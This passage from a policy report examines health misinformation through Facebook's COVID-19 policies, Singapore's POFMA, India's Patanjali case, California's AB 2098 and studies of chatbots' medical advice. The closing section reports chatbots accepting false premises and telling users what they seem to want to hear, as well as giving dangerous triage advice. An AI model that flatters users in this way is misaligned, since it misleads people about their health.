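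Facebook seems to have stretched its rule to ban that claim. In Brief19's *Facebook’s Approach to Covid-19 and Vaccine Misinformation* (2021), two Facebook policy managers listed it among hoaxes that fact-checkers had debunked, but the rule required a finding from health authorities. It is also hard to see how a theory about the virus's origin would cause imminent physical harm.

Meta later had to change a banned claim about the death rate as well. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta review all 80 claims regularly, consult dissenting experts and publish a log of changes. The Board also wanted Meta to define "false" by the best evidence available at the time.

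Another weakness of deferring to a health authority is that its position can change when the research has not. This became clearer after the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism in 2025. A platform that relied on the CDC alone would have had to reconsider its ban on claims that vaccines cause autism.

Meta told the Oversight Board that it removed 27 million items from Facebook and Instagram as COVID-19 misinformation between March 2020 and July 2022, and restored 1.3 million of them (about 5%) after appeals. The true error rate is unknown because Meta did not review every appeal.

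### Fewer posts, but no clear fall in engagement

In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) tested whether the removals reduced engagement, meaning comments, shares, likes and other reactions. They used CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts, to find 216 pages and 100 groups that mainly discussed vaccines in English. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group. The sample included 114 anti-vaccine and 102 pro-vaccine pages, but 92 anti-vaccine groups and only eight pro-vaccine ones. The pages and groups had produced about 710,000 posts in total.

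The study used a comparative interrupted time-series design. The researchers fitted a statistical model to weekly data from 15 November 2019 to 15 November 2020, then projected it to 28 February 2022 to estimate what would have happened without the removals. The projection began three days before Facebook deleted Stop Mandatory Vaccination, one of its largest anti-vaccine pages. The comparison group was pro-vaccine pages and groups, since vaccine news should affect both sides but Facebook was targeting only the anti-vaccine side.

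| | Posts compared with projection | Engagement compared with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | −51%* | −27% |
| Pro-vaccine pages | −28%* | −22%* |
| Anti-vaccine groups | −68%* | +33%* |
| Pro-vaccine groups | +15% | +9% |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Facebook had removed 37 of the anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the anti-vaccine groups by the end of the study. It had also removed 12 pro-vaccine pages and three pro-vaccine groups, so the policy may have hurt some of the people it was meant to help.

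Anti-vaccine groups had about a third as many posts as projected, but their engagement was a third higher than projected, or roughly four times the expected engagement per post. Growing interest in vaccines might explain the rise in engagement, since it was not significantly different from the rise in pro-vaccine groups.

A larger share of the remaining content on anti-vaccine pages alleged severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines or promoted alternative medicine. Links to the lightly moderated platforms BitChute, Rumble and Gab became about three times as common in both pages and groups.

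### Did Facebook's design defeat the policy?

Broniatowski and colleagues think the removals failed because Facebook's design gave people several routes to the same material. Links between anti-vaccine pages became much rarer, but the remaining pages still formed one connected network. Some pages and groups also posted the same link within 33 seconds of each other, so copies survived if Facebook deleted one post. This coordination fell by more than half, but new groups reconnected parts of the network that the removals had separated.

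The news feed was a third route, because Facebook showed people more of the posts that drew reactions. In September 2020 it stopped counting angry reactions when ranking posts. Angry reactions then made up a smaller share of the reactions to anti-vaccine posts, and the kinds that still counted made up a larger share. The researchers interpret this as users getting around the change, though reaction counts cannot show why people clicked. CIDRAP's *Facebook's policy on anti-COVID vaccine content didn't stop users from finding it* quotes Broniatowski as saying that motivated users are "just using the system the way it's designed to be used".

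The study is better evidence that engagement stayed high than that the policy had no effect. The estimate for anti-vaccine pages is compatible with anything from a 72% fall in engagement to a 90% rise. The first COVID-19 vaccines also arrived within weeks of the policy, so engagement might have risen much further without the removals. Pro-vaccine pages are an imperfect comparison because Facebook removed some of them too.

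The researchers could not see private groups. Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech said of an earlier version of the study that outsiders could not tell how much activity had moved to those groups (Hendrix, 2022, *Researchers find evidence Facebook policy to prevent vaccine misinformation produced only temporary*). Engagement is also poor evidence of belief, as Altay and colleagues warned. Some experts told the Oversight Board that the removals had substantially reduced misinformation, but they lacked the internal data to show it.

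### Labels reached few posts, and the general ones did nothing measurable

Rosen reported that 95% of the time, people who saw a Facebook fact-check label in March 2020 did not go on to view the post. In late 2022, 10% of Facebook users and 43% of Instagram users uncovered posts behind a warning screen. These figures suggest that many people leave such screens in place, but Meta did not compare them with figures for the same posts without labels, and people scroll past most posts anyway.

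Fact-checkers could not keep up with the posts in their queue. Meta told the Oversight Board that they never reviewed the overwhelming majority, although it said most of the unreviewed posts were not false. Software helped by finding duplicates, and in April 2020 about 7,500 fact-checking articles led to warnings on 50 million posts. But a rating did not carry over automatically to a post that made the same claim in different words.

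Meta tested its information panels in an experiment with four groups of users. One group saw the panels as usual, one saw each panel at most once every three days, one saw each at most once every 30 days, and one saw none. The amount of COVID-19 misinformation did not differ significantly between the groups. The panels also had no detectable effect on whether people read or shared misinformation that fact-checkers had identified. People clicked on the panels most often when they saw them at most once every 30 days, which suggests that frequent repetition made them easier to ignore. Meta stopped using the panels for COVID-19.

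Even perfect fact-checking would have missed much of the material that put people off vaccines. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes research by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who estimated how much each link would lower people's intention to get vaccinated and multiplied that by its views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged were more persuasive, but far fewer people saw them. According to CIDRAP, unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered intentions by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged ones. Many of the unflagged links led to stories from respectable news outlets, such as a report about a healthy young person who died after a vaccination.

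Part of that gap may be due to successful fact-checking, because Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer people. Facebook also sometimes demoted "shocking stories" about vaccines, even if they were potentially true. That addressed the larger problem, but it meant limiting the reach of accurate news because of what readers might conclude from it.

### The platforms retreat

In July 2022, Meta began to reconsider its bans on COVID-19 misinformation. In *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*, Clegg (2022) noted that reliable information had become easier to find and that life was returning to normal in many countries. The Oversight Board advised Meta to keep the bans while WHO's global emergency lasted. WHO ended the emergency in May 2023, and in June Meta dropped the rules in countries without an emergency of their own, including the United States.

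Later changes had more to do with politics. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to a congressional committee that the Biden administration had "repeatedly pressured" Meta to remove COVID-19 content, including satire, and that the pressure was wrong. He also acknowledged that Meta had made the decisions itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Says White House ‘Pressured’ Meta to Pull Covid Posts* (2024).

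In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and adopt Community Notes, a system that X (formerly Twitter) already used. Users write corrections, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. This guards against one-sided corrections, but it takes time and works only for posts that many people can see. In September 2025 YouTube said it would offer a way to return to the platform to creators it had banned under COVID-19 and election rules that no longer applied.

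Broniatowski and colleagues had recommended changing how platforms are designed and suggested something like building codes for them, but the companies mostly dropped the rules instead.

### A fake report about a Czech cardiologist

In early 2026 a video on Facebook appeared to show a Czech news anchor reporting that a prominent cardiologist had died after somebody pushed him under a metro train. AI had generated the report, and the supposed footage of his death came from an unrelated incident in New York. In a fake final interview, the cardiologist appeared to accuse doctors and pharmacists of keeping patients ill and to promote a miracle cure for clogged blood vessels.

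*Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) recounts that Demagog, a fact-checking project that works with Meta, flagged the video. Facebook eventually removed it, probably because Meta still bans miracle cures. But the profile that posted it was soon active again, spreading more conspiratorial content.

Meta had relaxed its approach to AI fakes by then. In July 2024 it moved manipulated media from the removal section of its misinformation policy to the labelling section. Čejková objects that labelling leaves users to do the checking. Here, an "AI-generated" label would have been accurate and would have cast doubt on the cardiologist's supposed interview, but a heart patient would not have learned from it that the cure was useless.

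Meta has added credibility to some fake medical sources. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), the Spanish fact-checker Maldita found 25 Instagram accounts on which AI-generated doctors and healers promoted supplements and other dubious products. The accounts had around 390 million views in total and carried blue "verified" badges, which are a kind of source label, even though the doctors and healers did not exist.

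### What a chatbot developer could do with a list of banned claims

A chatbot developer could check each answer against a list of dangerous claims before the user saw it, rather than search for false posts among billions. It could also retrain the model if the same mistake kept appearing. Someone determined to find anti-vaccine material could switch to another chatbot, much as Facebook users followed links to Rumble. But a parent who asks about a dose usually isn't trying to get around the rules, so evasion, Facebook's main difficulty, would matter less for sincere questions.

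A list of known false claims would still miss most medical errors. It might stop a chatbot from saying that vitamin C cures COVID-19, but not from leaving out the daily limit for paracetamol. Software that looks for copies of a known falsehood would also work poorly, because a chatbot can word the same mistake differently each time.

Mistakes in a chatbot developer's list of banned claims would be harder to notice than mistakes on Facebook, where people could see that a post had been removed and could appeal. In early 2021, if a developer had banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, users would have seen only a confident denial. Developers that use such lists should publish them, with the evidence for each entry and the dates of any changes.

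Independent evaluation would also be difficult. Broniatowski and colleagues could count public posts and reactions using CrowdTangle, which Meta closed in 2024. Researchers can test a chatbot with their own questions, but only the developer knows how many real users received a particular answer. Regulators could ask developers for regular figures on dangerous answers, as the Oversight Board asked Meta to report its enforcement by country and language.

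Facebook's most useful precedent may be its notices to people who had liked or commented on a post that it later removed as harmful COVID-19 misinformation. It began sending them in 2020, and by December of that year they explained what was false. A chatbot developer that keeps users' conversations could send similar corrections to everyone who had received a dangerous answer, much as the FTC made the seller of Whole Leaf Organics notify his customers.

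## Government action against false health statements in Singapore, India and California

A government that wants to correct or punish false health statements usually has to define them in law, whereas Facebook could delete a post without proving to a court that it was false. Singapore, India and California have defined such statements very differently. Singapore lets its ministers decide what is false. India bans advertisements for cures of certain diseases, whether or not the cures work. California relied on "contemporary scientific consensus", but a federal judge found the phrase too vague and the state repealed the law. Legislators did not write any of these laws for chatbots, although Singapore's would probably cover a chatbot's answer that only one person saw.

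### Singapore's correction orders

Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (POFMA) (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) took effect in October 2019. Any minister can use it against a false statement of fact that has reached people in Singapore online if the minister thinks that doing so is in the public interest. The public interest includes protecting public health and preventing a loss of public confidence in the government.

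The usual order is a correction direction. It requires whoever made the statement to post a notice saying the statement is false, giving the government's version, or both. They must comply at their own expense, even if they had no reason to doubt what they wrote. An individual who refuses risks a fine of up to S$20,000 and a year in prison. Knowingly spreading a harmful falsehood is a separate crime, with a maximum sentence of five years.

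On 24 October 2021 Singapore's health minister used this power against Truth Warriors, a website that argued against COVID-19 vaccines. The Ministry of Health's *Issuance of Correction Direction under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation* (2021) identifies two false claims: that the most vaccinated countries had the most cases and deaths per capita, and that vaccines do not prevent transmission. The website had to put a correction at the top of every page containing them. It had also promoted ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, and the ministry warned readers not to treat themselves with it.

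In its ruling on transmission, the ministry accepted that vaccines "do not completely stop viral transmission" but pointed out that they reduce the risk. The website's claim was true if "prevent" means stop altogether, but false if it means make less likely. The ministry did not have to choose between these meanings, because POFMA treats a statement as false if it is misleading or only partly false. The ministry was also describing the evidence as of the previous day. Vaccines proved less protective against infection with the Omicron variant, which emerged a month later, but a correction order with no expiry date stays in force until a minister or a court ends it.

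The investigation took ten months. In August 2022 the POFMA Office (2022), which administers the law, gave one of the website's administrators a 12-month conditional warning, which meant she could face prosecution for the original offence if she reoffended. She had told investigators that she checked the credentials of the articles' authors but could not be certain that the articles were true. The office did not report whether the website ever displayed the notices, so the case shows that the government could find and warn someone, but not whether any readers saw the correction.

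Some publishers refuse to obey government orders. By 15 February 2020, the Facebook page States Times Review had ignored every order it had received, including one over a claim that Singapore had run out of face masks (Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information, *"States Times Review Facebook Page" Declared as a Declared Online Location*, 2020). The government then told the page to display a warning about its history of falsehoods. When it did not, the government ordered Facebook to block the page in Singapore (Mothership, *Facebook blocks States Times Review page from S'pore users*, 2020). Facebook obeyed but called such orders "disproportionate" (The Nation Thailand, *Facebook 'deeply concerned' about Singapore order to block page*, 2020).

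The table, based on the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026), shows how often the government has used its main powers.

| Order | Who receives it | What they must do | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | The person who made the statement | Post a correction, though the original can stay up | 146 |
| Targeted correction direction | The platform that carried the statement | Show a correction to users who access it | 39 |
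| General correction direction | Platforms, newspapers or broadcasters | Show a correction to all users or readers | 5 |
| Stop communication direction | The person who made the statement | Make it unavailable in Singapore | 0 |
| Disabling direction | The platform that carried the statement | Block the statement in Singapore | 0 |
| Access blocking or disabling order | Internet providers or platforms | Block a whole website or page | 8 |

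These orders came from 92 cases, and one case can involve several orders. COVID-19 accounted for 21 of the 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023. Health cases therefore make up at least 23% of the 92, but the exact share is unknown because the office does not publish a total for other health topics.

Singapore can issue correction orders very quickly. On 14 August 2021, a Facebook user claimed that a three-year-old girl had died of COVID-19 and that her death had deliberately not been reported. The next day, the health minister ordered Facebook to show a correction to all its users in Singapore (Ministry of Health, *Issuance of General Correction Direction under the Protection from Online Falsehoods*, 2021). By comparison, the American case against Quickwork's vitamin claims took more than three years. However, the Singaporean order probably also told many people about a rumour they had never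 heard.

### The government as judge of its own critics

Someone who disputes a correction direction must first ask the minister behind it to change or cancel it. If that fails, they can appeal to the High Court. The court can set the direction aside only if the person did not communicate the statement, if the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or if compliance is technically impossible. It cannot do so because the person disagrees with the minister about the public interest. The direction normally stays in force during the appeal.

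The International Commission of Jurists' *Dictating the Internet* (2021) criticises this as insufficient judicial oversight. Human Rights Watch's *Singapore* (2021) reports that the government had used POFMA more than 50 times by mid-2020, mostly against people or publications that had criticised it. Several notices went to opposition politicians or parties during a nine-day election campaign. In Human Rights Watch's *Singapore* (2026), four rights groups call for the repeal of the law, which they describe as "inherently incompatible" with international standards on free expression.

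Singapore's government compares a correction notice to a right of reply. Readers can see both versions and "decide for themselves what is the truth" (POFMA Office, 2024). The government also points to its record in court. By March 2026, it had issued 24 correction directions against The Online Citizen, a news website, and its affiliated pages. Three were challenged in court, all unsuccessfully, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI-MinLaw Joint Statement on Print Correction Notices under POFMA* (2026). The challenges could have failed because the statements were false or because the grounds for appeal were very narrow.

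Health orders are easier to defend than most because outsiders can compare a claim about vaccines with research from other countries, but some have involved political opponents. In April 2021 Singapore's health minister ordered corrections on the Facebook pages of the opposition politician Goh Meng Seng and his party. The Ministry of Health's *Issuance of Correction Directions under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation* describes the order, which concerned claims that COVID-19 vaccination had clear causal links with strokes and heart attacks.

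The more basic objection is that only ministers can start the POFMA process. If Singapore's health ministry published something like the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism, no doctor or opposition party could use the law to attach a correction to it. The objection would be weaker, at least on health, if an independent medical body had the same power.

### A correction notice for a chatbot

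A private chatbot answer seems to fall within POFMA even though nobody has published it in the ordinary sense. The *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019) treats a statement as communicated once it is available online to "one or more end-users in Singapore". A minister can order a correction even after the statement has disappeared. Because the Act counts misleading statements as false, an order could cover the paracetamol advice that leaves out the daily limit, which a list of banned claims like Facebook's would miss.

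A chatbot's developer would probably count as the person who communicated its answer, because the developer's own system composes it. Social networks and search engines mostly do not count as communicators because they carry other people's material. The developer could argue that the user's prompt produced the answer, and a court might have to decide.

Finding the statement would be harder because the minister must identify it "in sufficient detail", so somebody would have to report the conversation or reproduce the answer in a test. The Act also allows orders that cover substantially similar statements or require notices to a specified group. A minister could therefore make a developer notify everyone in Singapore who had received the twelve-tablet advice. Facebook voluntarily sent similar notices to some of its users. The developer could appeal on the ground that it was technically impossible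 to find every version of the mistake.

POFMA also makes it a crime to create a bot with the intent to spread false statements, so the offence would not apply to a developer whose chatbot is merely unreliable.

Singapore has so far preferred a voluntary approach to chatbots. In its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* (July 2026), IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, asks companies to give every public chatbot an information card. The card should cover what the chatbot can do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report problems. IMDA suggests stating that the chatbot can make factual errors and that users should verify its answers before making important decisions. This statement closely resembles the general notice that most supplement buyers overlook. The reporting channel might achieve more, since it could alert someone who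 can fix a dangerous answer.

In September 2026 a member of Singapore's parliament asked whether the government would make baseline transparency disclosures compulsory for sensitive uses such as healthcare. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied that it would consider the possible harms and how well existing measures worked, but made no commitment (*MDDI's Response to PQ on Mandating Baseline Transparency Disclosures*, 2026).

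### India's case against Patanjali

India's Drugs and Magic Remedies (Objectionable Advertisements) Act of 1954 bans advertisements that promote a drug for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing any of 54 listed conditions, including cancer, diabetes and high blood pressure. The ban applies even if the drug works, so enforcing it does not require proving that a claim is false. Another part of the Act bans false claims about drugs in general.

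In 2022 the Indian Medical Association (IMA) petitioned the Supreme Court about Patanjali Ayurved, a company that sells products based on Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. The IMA accused Patanjali and its public face, the yoga teacher Ramdev, of a smear campaign against COVID-19 vaccination and modern medicine (Sharma, 2024, *SC closes contempt proceedings against Baba Ramdev Acharya Balkrishna*). Patanjali had also advertised its products as cures for certain diseases.

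On 21 November 2023, Patanjali's lawyer promised the court that the company would obey advertising law and make no casual statements about its products' medical efficacy. Onmanorama reported this promise in *Won't make casual statements claiming medical efficacy, Patanjali promises SC* (2024). A formal undertaking has the same force as a court order, according to the judges quoted in Verdictum's *Contempt Case Against IMA President Dr RV Asokan Closed*. Ramdev still held a press conference the next day, and Patanjali went on advertising.

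The court started contempt proceedings on 27 February 2024. By then, whether Patanjali's products cured anything mattered much less, because the judges only had to decide whether the company had broken its promise, which is far easier to prove than the falsity of a medical claim.

The judges rejected the first written apologies as insincere. Patanjali then apologised in newspapers, but on 23 April the court questioned the size of the notice, according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Closes Contempt Case Against Baba Ramdev And Acharya Balakrishna*. The judges asked whether it was as large as the company's usual advertisements, and Patanjali published a bigger one the next day.

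On 13 August 2024 the court closed the contempt case without a fine. It found that the company, Ramdev and the managing director, Acharya Balkrishna, had at first violated their undertakings but had since apologised without reservation and tried to make amends, according to SCC Online's *Patanjali Misleading Ads Case*. The Tribune's *Misleading advertisements case* reports that the judges warned they would reopen the case if the violations happened again.

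Patanjali's newspaper apologies were for disobeying the court. Unlike a Singaporean correction notice, they did not identify which of the company's claims a person with diabetes should disregard.

The president of the Indian Medical Association (IMA) also faced contempt proceedings, after he criticised the court in an interview and Patanjali's side asked the judges to take notice of it. The judges rejected his first apology, as they had Patanjali's, but eventually closed the case. Contempt protects a court's authority, so these proceedings drew the judges away from medical advertising and into a dispute with the doctors who had complained about it.

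### Lax enforcement and the self-declaration rule

The 1954 Act already banned much of what the IMA complained about, but the authorities had hardly enforced it. In February 2024 the court criticised the central government for its inaction. In April it found that officials in Uttarakhand, the state that licensed many of the products, had spent years passing files around instead of acting. Uttarakhand suspended the licences for 14 products later that month.

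On 7 May 2024, in *Indian Medical Association & Anr. Versus Union of India & Ors* (2024), the Supreme Court of India ordered advertisers to file a declaration that an advertisement was not misleading before running it. The order covered every kind of product, and the industry soon complained. On 9 July the court said it did not want advertisers to suffer because of its order and asked the central government to meet them. The government had by then advised that only food and health advertisers needed to file, and only once a year.

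A self-declaration is weaker than the American substantiation requirement, because an advertiser can sign the form without having any supporting studies. Its main use is probably to identify who is responsible if the advertisement turns out to be false.

In March 2025 the court told the states to set up complaint systems for misleading medical advertisements. It closed the main case that August, after three years of litigation in which Patanjali had apologised. The central government had meanwhile abolished one of the checks on companies like Patanjali, a rule that required makers of traditional medicines to get state approval for their advertisements. The court had suspended that change but later lifted the suspension.

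The 1954 Act would be a poor model for chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot what metformin is for should be told that it is a standard treatment for diabetes. If India treated chatbot answers as drug advertisements, a developer would have to withhold such accurate information along with quackery.

Contempt is more promising, since a chatbot developer makes repeated statements on a far larger scale than Patanjali did. But Patanjali could have cancelled its advertisements, whereas a developer cannot guarantee that its model will never make a particular claim again. Indian law punishes only a wilful breach of an undertaking, so an occasional dangerous answer would probably not be contempt. A court would do better to get an undertaking about things the developer controls, such as testing for a known error every month and fixing it within a set time, because it could then punish the developer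 for skipping the tests.

### California's attempt to define medical misinformation

California's AB 2098, a law passed in 2022, made it "unprofessional conduct" from 1 January 2023 for a doctor to give a patient misinformation about COVID-19. The state's medical board could discipline doctors for this, up to revoking their licences. The law covered only treatment or advice for a doctor's own patients, so a doctor could say the same thing on television without breaking it.

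The California statute quoted in *Høeg v. Newsom* defined misinformation as false information that went against "contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care". The standard of care is what a reasonably careful doctor would do. Courts know it well from malpractice cases, but they had no such experience with "contemporary scientific consensus".

Federal judges disagreed about whether doctors could understand the definition. Judge Fred Slaughter refused to block the law in *McDonald v. Lawson* and considered it likely constitutional, according to Turley (2023), a law professor who opposed the law. On 25 January 2023, Judge William Shubb reached the opposite conclusion in *Høeg v. Newsom*, a challenge by five doctors. He held that the phrase "lacks an established meaning within the medical community", as quoted by NCLA (2023), the legal group that represented them.

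Shubb asked "who determines whether a consensus exists to begin with", according to the legal blog post *Federal Judge Enjoins Physician Gag Law*. He also asked how many experts would have to agree, whether they should be practising doctors, researchers or health officials, and how recent their agreement had to be. He also found the definition grammatically incoherent because it combined consensus and the standard of care without explaining how they were related. Reason reported that doctors who could not tell what the law prohibited might avoid saying things that the First Amendment protects.

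Mask advice in early 2020 illustrates his objection. Until early April the CDC advised healthy Americans not to wear masks in public. A doctor who recommended them in March would have been right but would have contradicted the country's main public health agency. The objection is weaker for the claim that vaccines contain microchips, which no serious group of experts has ever accepted, but the law applied the same test to both claims.

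Shubb's order was preliminary and protected only the plaintiffs and their members, as The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, noted. California repealed the law effective 1 January 2024, before an appeals court had decided which judge was right. The medical board kept its older power to discipline doctors for negligent care, which can include bad advice about COVID-19.

The lead plaintiff, Tracy Beth Høeg, became acting head of the FDA's drug centre in December 2025. If California had defined consensus as the view of federal health officials, the definition would have been clearer, but one of the law's challengers would later have helped decide what counted as consensus.

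### Chiles v. Salazar and professional speech

A more precise definition would have solved only one of California's problems. On 31 March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about a Colorado law that prohibited licensed counsellors from practising conversion therapy on minors. Conversion therapy aims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. A Christian counsellor who used only conversation argued that the law violated her freedom of speech.

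The Court agreed with her by eight votes to one. It held that Colorado's law, as applied to talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint, because a counsellor could affirm a client's identity but could not try to change it. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny (Haynes Boone, *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law*, 2026). The state must have a compelling reason for the law and restrict no more speech than necessary, a test that few laws survive. The Court rejected Colorado's argument that it was merely regulating professional conduct.

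Medical opinion did not save the law. The American Medical Association opposes conversion therapy as potentially harmful and unproven, but Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "the people lose" when government turns "prevailing opinion into enforced conformity", according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling*. That reasoning would be a serious obstacle to another law like California's. A state could answer Shubb's questions by naming the exact guideline that a doctor must not contradict, but it would then be punishing one side of a medical disagreement even more openly.

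The ruling has limits. Gorsuch called the question before the Court "a narrow one" (quoted in Mauler and Osorio, *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but argued that states can still regulate professional speech through neutral rules (ReligiousLiberty.TV, 2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that Colorado was regulating medical treatment. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar*, a critical commentary, warns that the damage goes beyond conversion therapy because the Court treated what health professionals tell their patients as expressing a viewpoint, not as part of care. That concern is reasonable, since a doctor's advice is often the treatment itself.

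None of this gives a medical board power over a chatbot, because a chatbot has no licence. A board could still discipline a doctor who passed on a chatbot's wrong dose without checking it. A state would need another way to regulate answers that go straight to the public, such as treating the chatbot as an unlicensed practitioner or requiring its developer to disclose that it is AI.

*Chiles* could matter even there, if courts treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech. A law against chatbots saying that vaccines cause autism would target one viewpoint. A rule that any answer giving a paracetamol dose must include the daily maximum would be more likely to survive a challenge, because it would apply to every such answer without taking sides in a medical debate. It would also prevent the twelve-tablet mistake without requiring anyone to define misinformation.

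## Tests of the health advice that chatbots give

About a third of American adults asked an AI chatbot about health in the year to March 2026. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the answers were wrong, so estimates depend on experiments in which researchers grade chatbots' answers or watch what people decide after using one. In these tests, chatbots had a good deal of medical knowledge but often failed to convey it to people without medical training. Most of the tests used models from 2024 or 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. That weakens the case for a warning under every answer, but also gives users less reason to check the answers that are still wrong.

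### Who asks chatbots about health

OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to Trett and Wood (2026), two medical copywriters at a consultancy. The company had a health version of ChatGPT to promote, ChatGPT Health, which it announced on 7 January 2026. By July, ChatGPT had a dedicated space where users could share their medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026).

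Independent surveys cover mainly the United States. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health policy research group KFF, found that 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, the same share as had used social media. A West Health-Gallup survey put the figure at one in four, according to George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice*. The difference may be due only to the wording of the questions. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use grew most among first-time users and people aged 45 and over, who tend to have more illnesses and take more medicines than younger people.

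*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. People used chatbots to diagnose themselves and to learn more about lab results and treatments, and nearly all of them found the information helpful. People can find advice helpful even when it is inaccurate. Someone who received the advice that led to twelve paracetamol tablets a day would probably have called it helpful for at least the first few days.

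Most users in KFF's poll wanted quick advice, but some, especially younger adults, had trouble affording or getting care. The Gallup survey estimated that about 14 million Americans had skipped seeing a healthcare provider because of a chatbot's advice. Some of them presumably avoided a pointless appointment and others missed a diagnosis, but the survey's total doesn't separate the two groups. NORC found slightly higher trust in AI health information among people without regular access to care. These people have the most to gain from a good chatbot but are also the least likely to have a doctor who would notice a bad answer.

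### The Oxford study of people using chatbots

The best evidence on what happens when ordinary people use chatbots comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which reports a randomised experiment at the University of Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine having a medical problem at home.

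Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant had to choose a response and name the conditions behind that choice. Some could consult one of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

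The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how the models did alone with what they told participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right response when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
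| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 76% higher odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right response, which participants did 43% of the time overall, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Information got lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's first message left out important details in 16 of them. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. When the models suggested conditions, they offered an average of 2.21 per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so talking to the model had hardly taught them to pick the right one.

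The models also made mistakes. Two users described, in very similar words, the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended a partial American phone number and Australia's emergency number to a user in the UK. Asked to justify their choices, one participant wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

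A label could not easily fix this, because marking each of the model's statements for accuracy would not have supplied the symptoms that the user left out. Doctors ask questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues think that chatbots for patients will need a similar skill.

The study also suggests that developers would have overestimated how well their chatbots worked with real users if they had relied on either of two other tests. This matters to regulators who want developers to hold evidence for their chatbots' medical abilities, as the FTC requires of advertisers. The first test was medical exam questions, on which developers often cite their models' scores. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 such questions on the conditions in their scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users had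 got the answer right. In the second test, they replaced the human participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients chose the right response 57.3% of the time, and their results on particular scenarios were only weakly related to those of real people.

The participants were not ill or frightened, and they earned £2.25 for taking part, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a real headache. All three models are also obsolete. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better too. Repeating the experiment with a current model would be the most useful follow-up.

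### Half the answers were "problematic"

In February 2025 Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues tested five chatbots: Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. They asked each one ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Two experts rated the 250 answers. They judged 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026). The chatbots refused to answer only twice and seldom added a caveat, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026).

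Tiller's team deliberately chose subjects on which misinformation is common, so the results don't support headlines claiming that chatbots get half of medical questions wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives two of the questions: "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" The second assumes that raw milk has health benefits, so a chatbot that answers without challenging that assumption has already made a mistake. People do ask questions like that, and it is useful to know that chatbots accept the assumptions in them. But the error rate could be far lower for someone who asks what an ordinary blood test measures.

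According to Newsday (2026), the researchers attributed part of the problem to chatbots' tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Experts told the newspaper that versions released since the study can be more accurate but still cause problems.

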